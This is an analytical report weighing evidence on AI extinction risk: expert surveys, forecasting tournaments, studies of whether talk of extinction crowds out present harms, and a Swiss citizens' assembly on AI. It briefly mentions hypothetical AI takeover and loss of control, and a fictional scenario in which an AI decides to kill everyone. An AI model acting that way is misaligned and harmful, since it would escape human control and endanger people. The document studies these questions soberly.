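A debate between four speakers cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. The best-known attempt to find out is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

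AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, gives the response rate as 15 percent. The views of the other 85 percent could change the result substantially. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers, 150 reply, and 75 of those put the risk at 5 percent or more. If only 30 percent of the 850 who did not reply would have said the same, that adds 255, for a total of 330 of the 1,000. The median for everyone invited would then be below 5 percent, even though every reply was honest.

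AI Impacts took several precautions. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to open it. The organisers paid participants and sent reminders. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so it is unlikely that sceptics quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median answer of 5 percent. This is the best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure on their own.

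Those who replied may still have differed in other ways from those who did not. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but rated extinction as more likely. AI Impacts argues that these biases are small and partly cancel out. It is defending its own work, but a rival survey it discusses had a response rate of only 4 percent, although it was 53 percent larger.

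Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers would only show what AI researchers think, and publishing a paper on computer vision does not make somebody an expert on whether governments could contain a dangerous system. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts may be unreliable. Its more modest reason for collecting them is that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim whether or not 5 percent is a good estimate.

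### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one version of the extinction question. One version covered AI advances in general, another added a limit of 100 years, and a third covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answers were 5, 5 and 10 percent. The third should not be the highest, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The result suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster seem more likely, although no individual respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version.

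The effect was far greater for dates. AI Impacts reported that researchers gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", meaning the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the difference in meaning is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Campaigners can cite the same survey to show that experts expect human-level AI soon or that they don't.

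Analysts' choices also affect the results. Respondents gave a few probabilities for particular years, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that turning these into one timeline requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Both steps take judgement. If three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 10, 10 and 90 percent, the median is 10 percent but the mean is about 37. In 2023, the median answer to the general question about extinction was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

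Newer surveys need the same care. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result fits the mood of the summer's statements, but "slowing or stopping" combines people who would delay a model by a few months with people who would never build it. A government would need to know how many were in each group and how the organisers found their respondents.

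Interviews usually reach fewer people than surveys, but they can explore the reasons behind people's views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were chosen for their prominence, and even with a random sample of 25, the true share could have been anywhere from about 59 to 93 percent. It may be more useful to know that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased models earlier, but they also work for employers whose value depends on rapid progress, so it is hard to know which group to trust more.

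### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to record disagreement, as a survey does, and also to give participants a chance to resolve it. From June to October 2022, it brought together 80 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political and economic events. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

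The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent. Months of paid debate had done little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Individual estimates varied far more than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

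The tournament's figures look different beside those from other groups.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
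| 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Between 40% and 60% |

The questions differ, and AI advanced a lot between 2022 and 2026, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of whom the organisers asked. But people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already. An official who hears that "experts" or "informed members of the public" hold one of these views should ask how those people came to take part.

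Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but the tournament also included questions about nearer events, such as when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, sooner than either group expected.

Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions, including some by a newer forecasting panel, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the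 end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Researchers who publish at top conferences made a bigger mistake. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Alexander writes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Todd dates the solution to September 2026.

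These errors weaken the argument that policymakers should prefer the superforecasters' low estimates because of the forecasters' track record. That record comes largely from politics and economics, where the past is a better guide than it has been for AI. But someone can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that people will keep AI under control. By Todd's account, *AI 2027* has been among the more accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. That supports the scenario's predictions about the pace of AI, but so far provides little evidence about whether its fictional AI's decision to kill everyone is realistic.

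### What the experts disagree about

If experts remain far apart after months of discussion, it would help to know where their reasoning diverges. *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, studies this using existing conversations. In the revised version, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures.

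They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did every task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. A premise could be a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The models also supplied premises that a guest seemed to rely on but did not state, and about three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one.

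The next step was to pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, even if the two guests had never met. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions gave 9,222 pairs. Removing those in which one person appeared on both sides left 9,182. The models classified 82 percent of these pairs as real contradictions. They then searched for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two people settled everything else.

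One of the pairs develops LeCun's side of the Munk Debate. LeCun told Fridman that catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies when a single failure could be final.

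That pattern held more widely. On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 percent of root disagreements, forecasts 25.7 percent, facts 19.0 percent and values 11.1 percent. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 38.6 percent. On jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were forecasts, mainly about whether new work will replace old work as it has in the past.

Arguments about AI companions contradicted each other less often, in only about a quarter of the opposing pairs. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but doubted that comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in this debate than in the other two, though the sample was too small to establish this.

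The study's main weakness is that Fridman picks his guests, mostly people who like to talk about technology, so the results describe an argument among the kind of experts he invites. A garment worker or a benefits claimant might have raised more disagreements about values. The models also had to guess what speakers left unsaid, and speakers left value judgements unsaid more often than any other kind of premise. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This supports the reliability of the extraction, but not of the later comparison of thousands of pairs.

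Koçak and colleagues cite some support from a separate project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk spent months working through their differences. The experts reached little agreement, but the project also traced their dispute more to forecasts and beliefs about causes than to morals. If this is correct, better evidence could eventually narrow the disagreement over existential risk, for instance by showing whether safety measures keep up as models improve. It would not settle what to do in the meantime. LeCun and Yampolskiy can both find extinction unacceptable and still disagree about how much risk of it to accept in return for AI's benefits, which is a question of values on which neither has special authority.

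## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many people share Melanie Mitchell's complaint at the Munk Debate that talk of existential risk is a distraction, and the complaint is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one humanities scholar observed that vivid stories make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", whether or not it is the greatest risk. In June 2023, weeks after the statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied by asking why people should not care about both.

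The distraction argument is strongest when it rests on the limits of public attention, and it then holds even if AI could cause extinction. A parliament has a limited number of days, a ministry has a few AI specialists, and a newspaper has one front page. Extinction has an advantage in the competition for this attention because even a tiny probability multiplied by 8 billion deaths gives a large number. AI companies may also prefer rules for machines that nobody has built, since those rules cost them nothing today. Meanwhile, people whom existing systems have harmed, who often have little money or influence, wait longer for a remedy.

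The argument combines at least four claims, which need different evidence:

- Individual concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- News coverage: stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms.
- Research money: donors and governments fund work on catastrophic risk at the expense of work on present harms.
- Regulators' attention: officials who prepare for catastrophe do less about bias, fraud or working conditions.

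"Crowding out" can also mean either that present harms get a smaller share of resources or that they get fewer resources. Suppose a regulator has ten people working on present harms and hires five more to work on catastrophic risk. Ten people still work on present harms, but their share of the staff has fallen from 100 to 67 percent. If the regulator instead moves five of the original ten to catastrophic risk, only five are left working on present harms. Even that move would be a distraction only if those five were more useful working on present harms, which depends on how large the two kinds of risk are.

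### Three experiments on individual concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

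Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate dangers and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across the three topics.

Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI. In February, the main question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

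The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
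| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests would produce three or four p-values below 0.05 by chance alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the adjusted values matter.

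The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it. In May, however, people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, but this one narrowly missed the threshold.

The fall seen in May did not reappear in June. The unadjusted p-value for the June experiment (0.45) implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so Hoes and Gilardi cannot rule out an effect confined to Britain.

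Participants in the June experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could include human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too short to capture the difference.

Hoes does not seem to have hoped to vindicate people who worry about extinction. Her announcement of the results used the phrase "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a 2025 forum post, objects to that phrase but accepts the finding and argues that different worries about AI usually reinforce one another.

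### Why a survey cannot settle what institutions do

The experiments measured concern, which can rise for one risk without falling for another, so a survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten. But the distraction argument is mostly about limited resources such as time, and an official with one free afternoon has to choose which risk to work on.

Participants read the extinction headlines in addition to whatever else they had read that week. In a newspaper, however, a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits system, and readers may then never learn about that problem. Reading five headlines is also not equivalent to years of exposure to summits, statements and podcasts. The argument is mainly about the attention of ministers, editors and donors, who may respond differently from paid participants in an online survey.

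Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, consider the Zurich experiments alongside the institutional criticism and treat the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. That seems right, because the experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes individuals less concerned about present harms, but weak evidence about the other three effects.

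### Which harms the news covers

If extinction dominated news coverage of AI, it should be prominent in a large sample of articles. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published by national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI, and then to sort those effects into categories.

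| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception, weaker journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
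| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article can describe several harms. Societal harms were the most common in all six regions studied, followed by legal harms. Existential risk had its largest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent each, and its smallest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and environmental damage less often (0.7 against 2.4 percent).

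These figures contradict the idea that extinction dominates the news about AI. They are weaker evidence on whether it displaces other subjects, because Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of articles. A wave of extinction stories in the middle of 2023 could have displaced other subjects for a month and barely changed the total. A front-page story also counts the same as a paragraph deep inside the paper.

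The sample also excludes Latin America and articles in languages other than English, and the software failed to retrieve about three quarters of the articles sought, often because of paywalls. When Allaham and colleagues checked the language model against 1,060 effects that they had sorted by hand, it put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. They dropped six of their twelve categories because the model performed poorly on them. An error rate of that size could change the ranking of the smaller categories, but would be unlikely to hide a heavy press focus on extinction.

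Environmental damage is the present harm with the strongest case for being neglected, with about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. But even if every article on extinction had been about the environment instead, the environment would still have had far less coverage than jobs or privacy.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, which seldom explain how the distraction is supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument:

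1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment in AI; (b) technology executives dominate policy discussions and call for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and (d) political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from that harm.

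They then asked of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase than fear, since it could have both attracted the investors and frightened the public. More money for AI could also pay for work on present problems.

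Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that wealth and existing influence explain the executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does. They add that many academics and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement.

They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that their employment agreements kept them from warning regulators about safety, which suggests the company was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. The OpenAI example is limited evidence, though, because a company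 could silence its staff about present failures and still talk in public about distant ones.

Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Their main objection to the second premise is that attention is not always zero-sum. Independent audits, for example, might catch both a biased model and a dangerous one. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing racist text from a training dataset may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

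They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which is a fair verdict on the evidence critics have offered. It weakens the argument itself less, because the reconstruction joins the four effects with "and", whereas a critic needs only one of them to be real and serious. Newsom's deepfake bills show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, the second author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has done as much as any organisation to put extinction on the agenda.

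Swoboda and colleagues concede that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park emphasised existential risk. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. They defend this emphasis by comparing the summit with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local problems such as air pollution. The comparison works better for some harms than for others. A city can clean its own air, but a government in Nairobi cannot easily set the pay of data workers whose employers answer to companies in California.

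### The "visibility gap"

Twelve researchers, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell et al., 2024). They argue that the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, another set of international talks on AI, adopted a narrow technical idea of safety and gave priority to speculative catastrophes. They say this created a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the risks that governments discuss.

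A review of 167 papers, most from before August 2023, was meant to show what governments were missing. It sorted the harms in these papers into 14 categories and three levels: individual, social and biospheric (harm to the living world). A biased image generator can offend one person, spread a prejudice through a society and use electricity that adds to climate change, so a regulator who considers only the harm to individuals will underestimate the damage.

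Some harms go unnoticed because they are hard to measure, even though nobody is hiding them. An engineer can measure the electricity needed to train a model, but it is much harder to trace the damage from a mine that supplies the hardware, or to find out the conditions of people who label data for a subcontractor. Small harms spread over billions of people are even harder to see, even when the total is large.

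Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give a persuasive account of what a summit can miss, but they systematically coded only the academic papers, not the governments' documents. They also did not test whether talk of extinction caused the omissions, and they name other preoccupations of policymakers, including technical safety and risks to the adoption of AI.

They also want risk to be understood through "robust evidence that is observable". That standard suits bias and pollution, but applied strictly it would rule out any catastrophe that has never happened, and so would settle the dispute over existential risk by definition.

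Later studies confirm that official documents neglect some present harms, but suggest that talk of extinction is not always the cause. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI policy reports from US states, found that they rarely documented the energy that large models use or the low-paid workers who label their data. The same reports often praised AI's potential to help with climate change. Officials can also overlook a harm because they are enthusiastic about AI.

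According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), governments increasingly regulate AI safety as a technical problem and give too little attention to harms to people. Only 27 percent of countries have a framework that deals with AI's environmental effects, and 83 percent of those frameworks are non-binding. There has been more progress on gender, which 29 more countries have addressed since the index's first edition, but only 24 of the 55 countries with gender frameworks show evidence of putting them into practice. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) found a similar weakness in international documents, which treat gender-based harm inconsistently and lack strong enforcement.

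The number of countries addressing gender therefore grew during years when extinction was often in the news. That counts against a simple version of the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, though attention to gender might have grown faster without such talk. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is a clearer example of narrowing the range of harms discussed, although the UN panel soon covered the bias and privacy problems that the report left out.

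### Who pays for the research

The claim about money is the hardest to test, because donors announce grants one at a time and use different labels for similar work. The available figures show large sums for AI safety. The nonprofit FAR.AI announced money for research on frontier AI in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Britain's AI Security Institute leads an international fund for alignment research. Schmidt Sciences reports that the fund's backers include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

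AI ethics organisations receive less, but at least some gained funding as concern about extinction grew. The Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies said they intended to give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they set no timetable.

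Unequal funding does not show that one field took money from the other. Donors connected with effective altruism might otherwise have funded malaria nets or pandemic preparedness, in which case AI safety took money from causes unrelated to AI. A trade-off is more likely within a single public budget. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes British government money for science, supports the alignment fund, and two of its research councils helped pay for the study by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues. Tracking how such a body divides its AI budget from year to year would be a better test than adding up the sums announced in press releases.

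### Campaigning on jobs and children

Some people who worry about catastrophe have decided to talk about other topics instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

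On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each respondent saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3), and the repeated choices show which messages people tend to find more compelling.

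Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

The method measures relative appeal, so some theme had to come last even if every message was moving. Three messages are also few to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. Different wording might have helped existential risk in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but later report that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

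Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The fieldwork took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and extinction may seem less remote now.

The Seismic Foundation produced the study with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic uses media and data to raise awareness of AI and describes its aim as "making responsible AI a human priority". Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they are open about their strategy. They hope that public anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. An AI ethics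 researcher might welcome the help or resent the use of present harms to recruit supporters.

Their search data give some support to the strategy. Google searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak, around the May 2023 statement, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news stories linking a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little then. A present harm may have drawn some attention to catastrophic risk, although search trends cannot establish the cause.

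### Do present harms crowd out catastrophic risk?

The distraction argument also applies in reverse, since attention to present harms could crowd out work on extinction. Present harms have victims who can testify, sue and vote, whereas an AI takeover has had none so far. A politician who bans sexual deepfakes can point to a result before the next election, but one who prevents a catastrophe may never be able to prove it. If officials are short of time, they could easily postpone safeguards against unprecedented disasters.

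Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the most suggestive case. He objected partly because the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. He had signed several bills on present harms, so he already had AI laws to show voters. But he also cited the burden on California's AI companies and the danger to innovation, and those concerns might have been enough on their own to make him veto the bill. Governments have since dropped "safety" from the names of their summits, but that too may have had more to do with hopes of economic growth than with concern for people harmed by biased software.

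Hoes and Gilardi's design could help test the reverse claim, that talk of present harms distracts individuals from extinction risk, because one of their groups read only about immediate dangers. Their article focuses on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The sums going to AI safety make it hard to argue that attention to present harms has deprived the field of money, although its supporters may still think it receives far too little for the size of the danger.

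Trippenbach and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in their own plan. A campaign about children and chatbots might end with parental controls or content warnings, which could reassure parents but leave no institution able to test a frontier model before its release.

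## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly spend several days learning about a subject before giving their conclusions, whereas polls and message tests record what people think after a few minutes.

Most assemblies go through the same steps:

1. Organisers write to thousands of addresses and hold a lottery among the people who volunteer. They weight it so that the group resembles the population.
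2. Experts give evidence and answer members' questions.
3. Members deliberate, mostly in small groups with trained facilitators.
4. The group selects the issues it considers most important, usually by merging similar ones and voting.
5. Members write recommendations, approve them and hand them over.

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland published enough detail about these steps for readers to follow one widespread worry, that people will lose control of AI, from the first questionnaire to the final proposals.

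### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, convened the assembly with researchers from the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association specialising in lotteries and deliberation, designed it and ran it over two weekends in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the aim was to gather residents' concerns and expectations and turn them into proposals for political authorities and the wider community.

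The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. A letter asked people at these addresses to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would give up four days for the assembly.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | University-level education | On the political right | Living in Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 7,000 | | | | |
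| Questionnaires returned | 734 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Available volunteers | 177 | 24.1% | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| Members | 40 | 22.6% | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

The largest loss of potential participants came first, when 90 percent did not reply. Its effect is the hardest to assess because nobody knows what those people thought. The EPFL AI Center suggests that the deadline was short and that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI. Of those who replied, 87 percent had used at least one AI tool, so the pool may have included few people who avoid AI even before the lottery began.

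Compared with people who only answered the questionnaire, volunteers for the four days were in turn better educated, less often on the right, and more often from Vaud, EPFL's home canton.

The weighted lottery corrected some of this by giving under-represented volunteers a better chance. Of the 177 volunteers, about 87 had a university-level education, and 15 of them (17 percent) became members. Of the other 90 or so, 25 (28 percent) did. But organisers can weight a lottery only by what they have measured, so it could not make up for the absence of people who had no free weekends or no interest in politics, and the members turned out to be regular voters. The letters went to people aged 16 and over, but the published age groups start at 18 and add up to 100 percent, so apparently nobody younger took part.

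### The speakers and the five issues

Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center, gave the introductory talk. He covered the history of AI, how it works, its data, computing and energy needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Members then questioned two national politicians, Isabelle Chappuis of The Centre and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, about digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. The speakers on the second day were Salathé and Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++. The published report names no other experts.

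Small groups then drafted issues, and by the end of the first weekend a vote had produced eight clusters. On the third day members reduced these to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme, on the understanding that parts of it could come up elsewhere. Five working groups wrote two objectives for each issue. On the last day, members drafted proposals and settled their disagreements by vote.

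The five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of content, and responsible practices. Members' proposals included a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and a task force on cybercrime. Members were meant to make two proposals to society and two to policymakers on each issue, 20 in total, but the English version contains only 19.

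### What happened to the worry about control

The questionnaire had asked the 734 respondents about six possible problems. Most of them can be matched to something the assembly proposed.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned | Place in the assembly's output |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | Task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Label showing where content comes from |
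| Loss of privacy | 65% | Data protection, under responsible practices |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Preamble only |
| Lost jobs | 59% | An issue of its own |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | No specific proposal |

Even when respondents could choose only two priorities for Swiss policy, 40 percent included preventing uncontrolled AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. By comparison, 41 percent chose ethics and transparency, and 68 percent chose data protection.

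None of the five issues is about losing control of AI. The preamble comes closest, because in it members call for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence". This is a somewhat different concern, since a bank's software can refuse loans without any human involvement and still be completely under the bank's control. The EPFL AI Center's web page *Citizen's Assembly on AI* could give a different impression, because it describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control".

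The speakers may have influenced which topics dropped out. Loss of control is not among the topics the report lists for their talks, though members may have asked about it. The talks may also have affected the proposals. After hearing an EPFL professor discuss open models and Swiss initiatives, members asked for lasting funds for Apertus, a Swiss open language model, and for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. But universities were already popular with survey respondents before the talks, so members might have asked for this anyway.

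The national remit may also have discouraged the subject, because members were writing mainly for Swiss institutions and a new office in Bern could do little about a model in California. But the remit did not rule it out. Members could have asked Switzerland to press for a treaty, and they did ask for an international legal framework on copyright.

Or the members may have had other priorities. They chose the issues themselves, but the report does not give their own answers to the question about uncontrollable AI. Even a random draw of 40 people from a population in which 63 percent are worried would usually include between 19 and 31 worried people. Some members may also have been worried but not known what to propose.

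The report supports only the conclusion that members who were free to choose settled on other subjects. It does not name the eight clusters or give the votes, so it cannot show why. The theme members dropped on the third day could have been the control of AI or something unrelated.

### Members came to like AI more

Of the 40 members, 39 answered an exit survey about the experience. On average, they viewed AI more favourably than before. EPFL AI Center calls the change statistically significant, but the main report does not give its size or mention a control group.

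Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell what caused the change. Members had deliberated, but they had also heard two talks by the co-director of an AI centre, which hosted them for four days. News coverage of AI may also have been favourable that month. The organisers could have separated the effect of the assembly from that of other events in November by sending the same questions, before and after the assembly, to the 137 volunteers who did not become members.

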